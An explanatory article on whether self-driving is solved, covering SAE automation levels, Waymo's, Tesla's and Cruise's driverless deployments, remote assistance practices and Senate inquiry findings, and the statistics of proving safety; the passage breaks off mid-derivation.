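# Is self-driving solved? Driverless deployment and the evidence on safety

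## What it would mean for self-driving to be solved

A self-driving car drives itself, so nobody inside has to watch the road. The sensors, computers and software that drive it are called an automated driving system. Universities were demonstrating early versions in the 1980s, and by 2026 people in several American cities could hail a taxi with an empty driver's seat. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a project inside Google, runs the best-known of these taxi services. Tesla, the electric car maker, sells driver assistance to private owners and has started its own taxi service. People who have built or funded automated driving systems disagree about whether self-driving is solved.

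Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called self-driving solved, or nearly solved, since 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that in March of that year he told a conference of the chipmaker Nvidia that he almost viewed it as a solved problem, and added, "We know what to do, and we'll be there in a few years." By June 2016 he was calling it "basically" solved, although CDRinfo's *Tesla's Musk Talks About Robot Cars, People on Mars* (2016) reported that he still considered driving at 30 to 40 miles per hour in cities "a little dodgy". That is a large exception, since taxis earn much of their money on such streets. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, quoted him as saying that complete autonomy was less than two years away and that regulators would need at least another year and billions of miles of data.

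The two years ran out in 2018. In December 2025, when Tesla's taxis in Austin still carried an employee who could take control, Musk said that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" and that only validation remained. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk claims driverless Robotaxis coming to Austin* reported the remark alongside a decade of missed deadlines. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" at Davos in January 2026 and forecast that Tesla's taxis would be very widespread in the United States by the end of the year. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders that he was 99% confident of driverless Teslas working "everywhere on Earth next year". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) pointed out that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel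 or pedals, was still running only inside fixed map boundaries.

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 why self-driving had taken a decade, he rejected the premise, saying "self-driving cars are nowhere near done still". He said that there were very few cars, that they did not pay for themselves, and that each new environment would take more work. He also thought the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive, because people in remote centres help the cars, perhaps more than the public supposes. He was guessing about this last point, as he told Patel he knew nothing of the specifics of Waymo's system.

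Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, stands somewhere between the two. In The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025), he declined to say when a car would drive anywhere a human can. He said the technology was less of a challenge than building confidence that it can cope with any situation. In 2026 John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested to him that Waymo had mostly solved driving. Dolgov answered that the engineering was not done, but that he saw no gap in the core technology. Waymo could not simply move a car from San Francisco to London, because it would have to collect data there, adapt the system and validate it.

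The three people partly disagree and partly use the same word to mean different things. Engineers' terminology helps separate the two.

### The driving task, the operating domain and the levels

Most of that vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016, starts from the driving task, which covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to events, and choosing when to turn or change lanes. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, as SAE International's *J3016* (2016) spelled out, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

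A system's operating domain is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and times it was built for. It might be dry motorways by day, for example, or the central districts of a single city at any hour. Dolgov told Collison that Waymo first thinks about factors such as freeways, snow, fog and traffic density, and only then asks whether a given city falls inside the domain.

With these two ideas in hand the six levels are easy to state.

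| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person; the car may warn or brake for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | A person, with help in either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road at all times | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | The system, in certain conditions; a person in the driver's seat takes over on request | A traffic-jam feature that hands back control when snow begins |
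| 4 | The system, inside its operating domain, with nobody ready to take over | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | The system, wherever and whenever a person could drive | None |

Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

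The levels describe who is responsible for what in a given design. The numbering misleads people into seeing a ranking, but *Automated driving*, SAE International's short guide, warns that the levels are descriptive and imply no order in which products must reach the market. They also don't measure difficulty, quality or how often a vehicle crashes. A shuttle that drives slowly around a military base with nobody ready to take over is Level 4, while a car that crosses a continent as its owner watches the road, hands in lap, is Level 2.

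Waymo and Tesla disagree on whether it is possible to progress from Level 2 to Level 4, and both have a financial interest in the answer. Tesla's strategy is to improve driver assistance until it needs no driver. Dolgov told Collison that driver assistance and full autonomy are two different problems and that it is deceptive to place them on one scale. In August 2026 Waymo called the progression from one to the other a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo did not name the company.

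### When a Level 4 car cannot go on

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system must respond when something goes wrong, such as a sensor failing or fog putting the car outside its operating domain. SAE calls this response the fallback. At Level 3, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat, who has to drive. At Level 4, there may be no such person, so the system must itself bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a vehicle that malfunctions in a city centre and moves itself to a safe location. Depending on the failure, the car may pull off the road or stop in its lane.

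After that, the company steps in. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere tells the system which lane to take or suggests a path, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the remote person steers and brakes the vehicle directly. The 2021 revision of J3016 added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). The difference matters to Karpathy's complaint because a company that relied on remote driving would still need human drivers, but in an office instead of the vehicle. If neither kind of help works, the company has to send someone to the vehicle.

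The definition of Level 4 does not require the car to finish the trip. A taxi that pulls over safely and waits has still done what its designers promised.

### Four senses of "solved"

The word can carry at least four meanings, and the evidence that would settle each is different.

1. **Driverless:** a car can drive the public with no human driver or minder aboard.
2. **Safer:** it does so more safely than human drivers inside its operating domain.
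3. **Everywhere:** it can do so wherever people drive.
4. **At scale:** it can do so in large numbers, at a bearable cost and with little human help.

Months of ordinary trips for paying members of the public, with no employee in the car and nobody steering remotely, would confirm that self-driving is solved in the driverless sense. A single ride would not be enough. Waymo drove Steve Mahan, a legally blind man, through Austin with no driver in 2015, but it didn't open its paid driverless service to the public until 2020, according to Dolgov's account in The Michigan Engineer. A company's claim to have solved driverless operation is false if it keeps a safety driver (an employee in the car who watches the system and can take control), or if its records show remote staff driving the difficult stretches.

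If "solved" means safer than human drivers, testing the claim requires the cars' crash rate per mile, the human rate for the same kinds of crash on the same roads, and enough miles to rule out luck. IIHS researchers provided this kind of evidence when they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. A crash rate no lower than the human rate would count against the claim. If a company publishes no mileage, the claim remains untested for its cars.

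The claim that a car can drive everywhere is far easier to refute than to confirm. One road or one season in which people drive and the system does not would refute it. Nobody can test every road, so confirming the claim would take years of service with no exclusions, including the remote mountain roads and extreme winters that Dolgov mentioned when he defined Level 5 for The Michigan Engineer. Waymo does not claim that its cars can drive everywhere. Dolgov told Collison that winter alone affects the whole system, because the sensors need heating and cleaning and the car has to control itself on ice.

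Judging whether self-driving works at scale means looking at costs and staffing more than at driving. The main measures are the cost per mile, including the car, its sensors, the depot and the remote staff, and the number of cars each remote worker looks after. Self-driving would not work at scale if staff grew in step with the fleet, or if each ride lost money however many cars a company ran. Karpathy's test is the most demanding. He told Patel that by self-driving he usually means "self-driving at scale", a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo is a long way from that. In the places and years that the IIHS study covered, 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion, or roughly one driverless mile for every 4,400 human miles. Growth since then has been quick. At the 4 million miles a week that Dolgov reported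 to Collison in 2026, Waymo would pass those 50 million miles in about three months.

Companies need not achieve these senses of "solved" in a fixed order. A company could run a large and profitable fleet in sunny cities and never drive in snow. Another could run driverless cars that crash more often than human drivers do. Karpathy and Dolgov contradict each other less than they seem to, because they are talking about different senses. Karpathy grants that the technology has "crossed a threshold where it kind of feels real" but denies that it works at scale, while Dolgov claims a working driverless service and puts no date on driving everywhere. Musk disagrees with both, because his forecast for 2027 is about driving everywhere.

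### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long delay to what he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He claims that each further nine, which cuts failures tenfold without eliminating them, takes about the same amount of work as the last. If *p* is the chance of a failure in any given mile, the number of nines is *n* = −log₁₀ *p*, and the total work grows in proportion to *n*.

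A prototype that makes a serious mistake every 10 miles has one nine of reliability, and it can look perfect over a short demonstration route. Each additional nine multiplies the distance between mistakes by ten. Karpathy told Patel that his five years at Tesla had brought two or three nines, which works out to between 20 months and two and a half years for each. Patel suggested that a human makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, which is 5.6 nines. At Tesla's pace, the prototype would need roughly eight to twelve years to gain the other 4.6. This estimate is rough, because Karpathy was unsure of his count, and Patel's alternative wording, one mistake every seven years, matches the mileage figure only for a person who drives 57,000 miles a year. But it does show how a car can give a perfect demonstration and still need a decade of work. Karpathy had a faultless Waymo ride around Palo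 Alto in about 2014 and thought at the time that the finished product was very close.

Equal work per nine is a rule of thumb, and there are reasons to think a later nine could take less work or more. Dolgov told Collison that large general-purpose AI models now give Waymo big gains across the board, which would reduce the work for each nine. But later nines involve rarer events. Inverse's *Waymo CTO Dmitri Dolgov on Dust Storms, Lidar, Tesla, and Expansion* gives the example of Phoenix's occasional dust storms, from an earlier stage of what developers there called "chasing nines". A fault that appears once in a million miles takes a thousand times as much driving to find as one that appears once in a thousand miles, even if it is no harder to fix. Unless a bigger fleet or a good simulator exposes these rare faults, each nine should take more work than the last.

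The same arithmetic explains why Dolgov separates driver assistance from autonomy. He told Collison that an engineer can take an off-the-shelf model that handles images and text, retrain it to output a path for the car, and get a system that drives well in normal conditions. That system would still be orders of magnitude less reliable than a driverless car needs to be. It might be good enough with a person watching the road, because it would then need far fewer nines of reliability on its own.

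In late 2025 a Tesla enthusiast, David Moss, drove 2,732 miles coast to coast with Tesla's driver assistance. Karpathy praised the feat, days after Musk had called his understanding of Tesla's AI "dated", according to *Tesla's former AI boss*, a news report. A car that made a serious mistake every 3,000 miles on average would have about a 40% chance of completing such a trip without one. The drive is therefore good evidence for about three nines of reliability, but very little evidence for five or six.

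The number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. AGI Friday's *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention* credits Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's 1990s test vehicle, with 1.7 nines and Waymo with 6 or slightly more. The newsletter's writer calls the calculation naive, and it is, because Navlab's figure is based on the share of a journey that the vehicle steered by itself, while Waymo's is based on the miles between crashes that were its fault.

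### A car that never crashes but blocks the road

Consider a hypothetical taxi that never crashes but once a day stops mid-ride in a live lane and blocks traffic until someone intervenes. Dolgov described to Collison a fleet of about 3,000 cars that provides half a million rides and drives 4 million miles a week, or about 24 rides and 190 miles per car per day. At that rate, the taxi would be perfectly reliable if only crashes counted as failures, but if unfinished rides also counted, it would fail on one ride in 24 and have fewer than one and a half nines of reliability.

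A stuck car with nobody aboard can still count as driverless, since a Level 4 system may stop when it cannot continue. The label fits well if a remote worker suggests a path and the system drives on, but less well if the worker takes over the steering, because the car then has a human driver for those minutes.

The taxi also has a lower crash rate than any human driver. But that rate leaves out harm the taxi may cause without crashing itself, such as when a driver swerves around the stopped taxi and hits a cyclist, or when an ambulance is stuck behind it. A fair test of safety would also have to include crashes near the stopped taxi and delays to emergency crews.

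Whether the taxi can drive everywhere depends on why it stops. A breakdown does not count against it, because cars driven by people break down too. But if a competent driver could have continued from the same spot, then the taxi is reaching a new place every day where people can drive and it cannot. Removing the boundaries from its map would not fix that.

It fails at scale because the stopped cars would block too many streets. The staffing is manageable. If each car in the fleet of 3,000 needs one ten-minute rescue a day, the work takes 500 hours a day, or about 60 shifts. That is cheap next to paying 3,000 drivers, and the cost per car stays the same as the fleet grows. But a million such taxis would block lanes a million times a day, and the resulting delays to other road users would never appear in the company's accounts, so "bearable" has to mean bearable for those road users as well.

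A private owner also has no depot to call for help. Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and the software to let owners do so is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Ehsan reported that Musk told shareholders it would be dangerous to give remote recovery to "everyone on the internet" and that Tesla had to be careful about expansion.

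## Taking the human driver out of the car

All large robotaxi services have removed the human driver in stages. Most companies began with an employee in the driver's seat, and they still have remote staff who help when the software has low confidence in what to do. Tesla added two intermediate stages, putting an employee first in the passenger seat and then, according to press reports, in a car behind. Companies have used words such as "autonomous" at nearly every stage, so it helps to know where the employees were at each one.

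### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo began running cars with no one in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2017. When its taxi service opened there in December 2018, an employee sat behind the wheel. In 2019, some riders who had signed confidentiality agreements travelled with no one behind the wheel, and in October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to the public.

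San Francisco took longer, because California has separate permits for testing without a driver, for carrying passengers and for charging them. Waymo gave its employees driverless rides in the city in 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi-like services, allowed both Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Waymo kept a waiting list there until June 2024. In Los Angeles, it started with free driverless rides in March 2024 and dropped the waiting list that November.

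By February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and was providing over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In September it started opening the service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it had roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which also relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, about ten weeks later.

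Cruise ran cars without drivers but failed as a business. General Motors bought the start-up in 2016, and in June 2022 Cruise won California's first permit to charge the public for driverless rides, limited to nighttime and part of San Francisco. It expanded to other cities the following year. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

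Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with employees at the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had met the driverless definition of "solved" for sixteen months, but its fleet never came close to covering its costs.

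### Tesla

Tesla opened its Austin service to invited riders in June 2025 with a small number of Model Y cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but had no steering wheel there. A few weeks later, Tesla started a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had no permit for driverless taxis. Those cars had an employee at the wheel.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Electrek reported that the safety monitors had moved to another vehicle, citing footage of early rides that showed a second Tesla following the taxi. The footage can't establish what the people in the second car were able to do. If they could only watch, and collect the taxi if it got stuck, the ride was driverless. If they could stop the taxi over a radio link, they were still safety monitors, with a worse view of the road ahead than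 from the passenger seat. An inspection of the equipment in the following car and a log of any commands sent from it would show which was the case.

The escorted rides were some evidence that Tesla trusted its software to drive without someone ready to grab the wheel within a second or so, since nobody in a car behind can do that. They were no evidence that Tesla could run a driverless fleet cheaply, because a taxi with its own escort needs at least as many employees as a taxi with a driver.

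Tesla removed the monitors gradually. On 20 August, seven months after the first unmonitored rides, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without supervision. *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026) reported that the Cybercab joined the fleet at the start of September. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so Tesla can't put a safety driver back in it when something goes wrong, as other companies have done with their cars.

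TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla had driven a total of one million unsupervised miles and that Waymo led by 200 million. Waymo's fleet drives a million miles in less than two days.

### Other taxis and the first trucks

Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its taxi from the start without a steering wheel, so it did its supervised testing in ordinary cars fitted with the same self-driving system. It began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. Motional, which Hyundai controls, started driverless rides through Uber in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. Uber's customers there had been riding in Motional's cars since March, but with a person at the wheel (AiSeek, *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles*, 2026).

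In China, Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. That was less than two years after Waymo opened in Phoenix and two months after Cruise got its first permit. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, followed with driverless taxis in cities such as Beijing and Guangzhou. WeRide also started a commercial driverless service with Uber in Abu Dhabi in November 2025.

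Driverless trucks are further behind. In April 2025, the Pittsburgh company Aurora sent a truck between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. A few weeks later it put an employee back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, had asked it to. Aurora said the employee would observe, not drive. A count of empty driver's seats would have shown a step backwards, even though the software had not changed.

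US law limits the hours a truck driver may work, and carriers keep electronic logs to prove that they comply. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* reported that by December 2026 Samsara, which sells logging software, had extended it to the driverless trucks of Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI, so that carriers could record automated stretches without assigning the hours to a driver.

### Fleets and rides

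The operators publish different statistics at different times, so their figures are hard to compare. The numbers for Zoox, Aurora and the Chinese companies are about a year old, and all of these companies were planning to grow.

| Operator | Most recent figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 cars in October 2026; 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 | Stumpf; California regulator |
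| Baidu Apollo Go | More than 1,000 cars in May 2025; 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 | Baidu |
| Pony.ai | More than 1,000 cars at the end of 2025 | Pony.ai |
| WeRide | About 1,000 cars in January 2026 | WeRide |
| Tesla | One million unsupervised miles in total by about September 2026 | TechRadar |
| Zoox | About 50 cars in November 2025 | Zoox |
| Motional | Fewer than 24 cars available to riders in December 2026 | AiSeek |
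| Aurora | More than 100,000 driverless miles in total by October 2025 | Aurora |

The totals for Pony.ai and WeRide include cars that still had an employee aboard. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide, after a year in which the number more than doubled. The larger fleets in the table add up to roughly the same number.

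Waymo does not publish how many cars it has in each city, so *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) had to rely on a breakdown by Bloomberg. California's figures are more reliable because companies must report them to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates that California's September total was roughly 357,000 rides a week, nearly as many as Waymo's whole network provided in February. Nearly half of the miles had no passenger. Empty miles bring in no fares, but they are equally good evidence of whether a car can drive itself, since the software faces the same traffic.

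### Degrees of supervision

The people who supervise automated cars differ in where they sit and in what they can do from there.

| Supervision | What the person can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel | Steer or brake at once | Waymo's first paid rides, 2018; Tesla in the Bay Area, 2025; Motional until December 2026 |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Stop the car | Tesla in Austin from June 2025 |
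| Following car | Watch, recover the taxi and perhaps stop it | Reports of Tesla's first unmonitored rides, January 2026 |
| Remote driving | Steer and brake over a network | Tesla, at low speed and as a last resort; Baidu |
| Remote assistance | Answer a question or suggest a path | Waymo, Zoox, Motional since December 2026, Aurora, Pony.ai, WeRide |
| None | Nothing | No commercial operator |

Aurora's trucks also belonged in the top row once the observer was back in the seat, as far as an onlooker could tell. Baidu has promoted remote driving over 5G networks since 2020, while Pony.ai and WeRide describe their remote staff as assistants.

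Supervision drops most when people stop watching the road continuously. A monitor in the passenger seat can catch an error that the software has not detected, such as a drift towards a kerb that the system has misclassified as open road. A remote assistant who looks only after the vehicle sends a request will miss that error. Moving a monitor from the passenger seat to a following car reduces supervision much less, provided the monitor can still stop the taxi.

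Remote driving is also less common than the phrase "remote operator" suggests. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies what their remote staff could do. Aurora answered that it had designed its trucks so that nobody could steer, brake or accelerate them remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox also told Markey that their remote staff could not drive the vehicles.

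Tesla was the exception. Its remote staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its computer and change its destination. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can also take direct control as a last resort, but only if the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they can drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. This is meant to get a stuck car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla has since reported crashes while remote staff were driving.

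Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move off the road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Tesla's letter also said the Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025. Every taxi carried a monitor for the first seven months. Under SAE's definitions, the system could still have been doing all the driving then, but the public could not conclude from those rides that the monitors were unnecessary.

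### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Together with the company's letter to Markey, it gives a fairly complete account of how remote assistance works.

1. The system detects something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question. Waymo's software passes it to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request. Some requests go out even when the system could confidently proceed.
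2. While the question is open, the system keeps control of the car and keeps processing data from its sensors. In most cases it resolves the question before the agent has replied.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of the objects that the system has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. For the cones, the answer is which lane they close. In harder cases the agent can request a particular lane or draw a path for the car to consider.
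5. The system checks the answer against the current sensor data, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back into the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

Waymo published a video of the fifth step. An agent suggested a path to a car, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space. The agent then suggested that the car rejoin the road, and it did.

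If advice doesn't help, the car may stop, and a roadside crew comes to drive it away by hand. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes, the police and towing.

As this account suggests, the car can probably handle many requests without the agent, but for some it has to wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that in some cases they ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and some cars could not leave junctions with dead lights until an agent replied.

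Waymo has since made it possible to mark an area as having lost power, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests. This reduces the human work per car, because one person can mark the outage for every car in the area.

### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* at the end of March. The report combines the seven companies' replies with further figures his staff requested.

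| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
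| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

The senator's office criticised Waymo for its centres in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. These agents hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. The office also argued that the longer delay when agents work from abroad undermined Waymo's claim that physical distance matters little.

Network delay is a small part of the wait for remote assistance. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds that a Philippine agent's connection takes. If the agent then needs five seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car could travel 67 metres. Waymo said only that the full exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It should disclose the exact average and the longest waits. Network delay matters much more in remote driving, where the person has to react to a moving picture. Markey's office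 cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive remotely, did not give its delay.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said a raw count would not be informative because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility said companies count remote sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Both points are reasons to publish the definitions along with the counts. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6% now. The mix of problems has changed, but these figures don't show whether sessions became rarer, since a share can fall while the total rises.

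Waymo said in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also highlighted this figure. In the same letter, Waymo classed its "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential. Its representatives also declined to give the ratio when San Francisco's supervisors questioned them, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

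Human Progress, in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, took Waymo's ratio of remote agents to vehicles as proof that the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input. It contrasted Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

Waymo has too few agents for people to be secretly driving its cars. The cars cover four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour, day and night. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 of them are moving at any moment. That is 23 for each agent, more than one person could steer at once.

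But a service can have very few remote workers per car and still need them on nearly every trip. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles of the 24,000 driven in that time. This is an upper limit that assumes no idle time, and the true rate may be far lower. However, The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff intervened at a rate near this limit, once every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt said in response that Cruise's cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

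### Whether the human only moved out of sight

On 4 February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee about the staff in the Philippines. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, recalled that three people then contacted him with "gotcha" satisfaction, as though Waymo had admitted to something shameful. He thought people should talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal.

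Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made the best case for the critics. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he accepted that Waymo's agents do not steer, but argued that an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done some of the driving. Waymo calls the agent's answer one additional input. Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also one input to a modern car's computer, and the person pressing it is still a driver. He suggested that a Waymo car might properly drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help, then return to Level 4.

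The companies reply that their system keeps control throughout. Waymo noted in its letter that SAE's J3016 defines remote assistance and remote driving separately, and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked in 2025 that the work of Waymo's agents counted as assistance. The auditor applied a best-practice document from an industry consortium, and Aurora told Markey that it had "led the charge" to create the definitions in it. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what it describes, but weaker evidence on Koopman's point, since the industry itself defined the difference between advising and driving.

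Koopman is right that agents sometimes do part of the driving task, because SAE's definition of the task includes watching the road and responding to events. His Level 2 label fits less well, because the agent does not watch the road throughout the trip, and the system has to keep the car safe if the agent doesn't answer. A Waymo car can therefore remain at Level 4 even when a human does some of the perception for it.

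The promise that the system will reject bad advice deserves more doubt. Zoox assured Markey that its taxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, and other companies wrote much the same. Markey's office countered with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The safeguard is weakest in the cases for which the companies employ agents. A system can easily reject a path with a cyclist in it, because its sensors detect the cyclist, but rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the system sent the question because its own data were unclear.

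The dispute matters less for crash statistics than it may seem. Koopman himself wrote that the real question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together, and a fleet's crash rate already measures the two together. It includes any crashes caused by an assistant's bad answers and the miles made possible by good ones. The dispute does bear on how independent the cars are and how far a company can grow before it runs short of people.

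Waymo has a reasonable reply on growth. It told Markey that requests per mile have fallen materially and that requests do not rise in step with mileage. It also described the agents as a small part of a workforce that includes mechanics, cleaners, electricians and the professional drivers who test the cars. That helps its case on remote driving more than its case on cost, because a company has to pay those other workers too. Salvador reported that research suggests driverless taxi services redistribute work to other roles.

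### What to measure

Markey asked for the number of requests per thousand driverless miles and the share in which a human answer changed what the car did. He did not get these figures, which would be the most useful ones to have. Even a hundred requests that ended with an agent drawing a path would be strong evidence for Koopman's view, because a person did some of the planning in those cases. Requests that the system resolved by itself matter little, even if there are a thousand of them.

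Even this count would not show whether the help was necessary. Waymo acknowledged in a footnote to its filing with the Public Utilities Commission that nobody can be sure a car needed the assistance it received unless experts review each stop. A company could get closer to an answer by withholding replies to a random sample of low-risk requests for a minute or two and recording how many cars carried on correctly, how many stopped safely out of traffic and how many blocked the road. If nearly all of them carried on correctly, remote assistance would be a convenience that speeds up journeys. If a large share stood still, the service would depend on its agents, even if there were few of them. San Francisco's power cut was an accidental version of this experiment, but traffic lights were out across much of the city, so it is weak evidence about normal conditions.

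Testing the claim that the system keeps control requires a different trial. In a simulator, engineers could give the system wrong answers that a tired agent might give, such as that a red light is green or a closed lane is open, and publish the share it rejected. The results should separate errors that the sensors can contradict from those they cannot, because a high rejection rate for suggested paths would be weak evidence that the system also catches mistakes like the one with the school bus.

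Remote driving is simpler to measure. Tesla could publish how many minutes and miles its staff drove cars remotely, along with the reason for each takeover and the network delay at the time. A few minutes a month of low-speed recoveries across the fleet would barely weaken its claim to be driverless, but daily takeovers of most cars would refute it.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cited Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, on the need to regulate how operators use remote staff. California has begun to do so. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced new training and licensing standards for remote drivers and assistants, and new reporting requirements for system failures, immobilised vehicles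 and miles travelled. Immobilisations per mile will show the public how often remote help came late or failed, but the public would still need the companies' request logs to learn how often it came in time.

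## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Running cars without a driver shows that a company trusts its software, but whether that trust is justified depends on how often the cars hurt people. The worst crashes are so rare that a fleet could be dangerous for months before anyone could tell. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, or one in about 92 million miles. At Waymo's 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take 23 weeks to drive that far. If its cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, it would still have a 42% chance of completing its first ten weeks without a death.

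### The zero-event rule

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and let λ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving all *n* miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is almost exactly e^(−λ*n*). By convention, statisticians reject any value of λ that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

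e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*n*.

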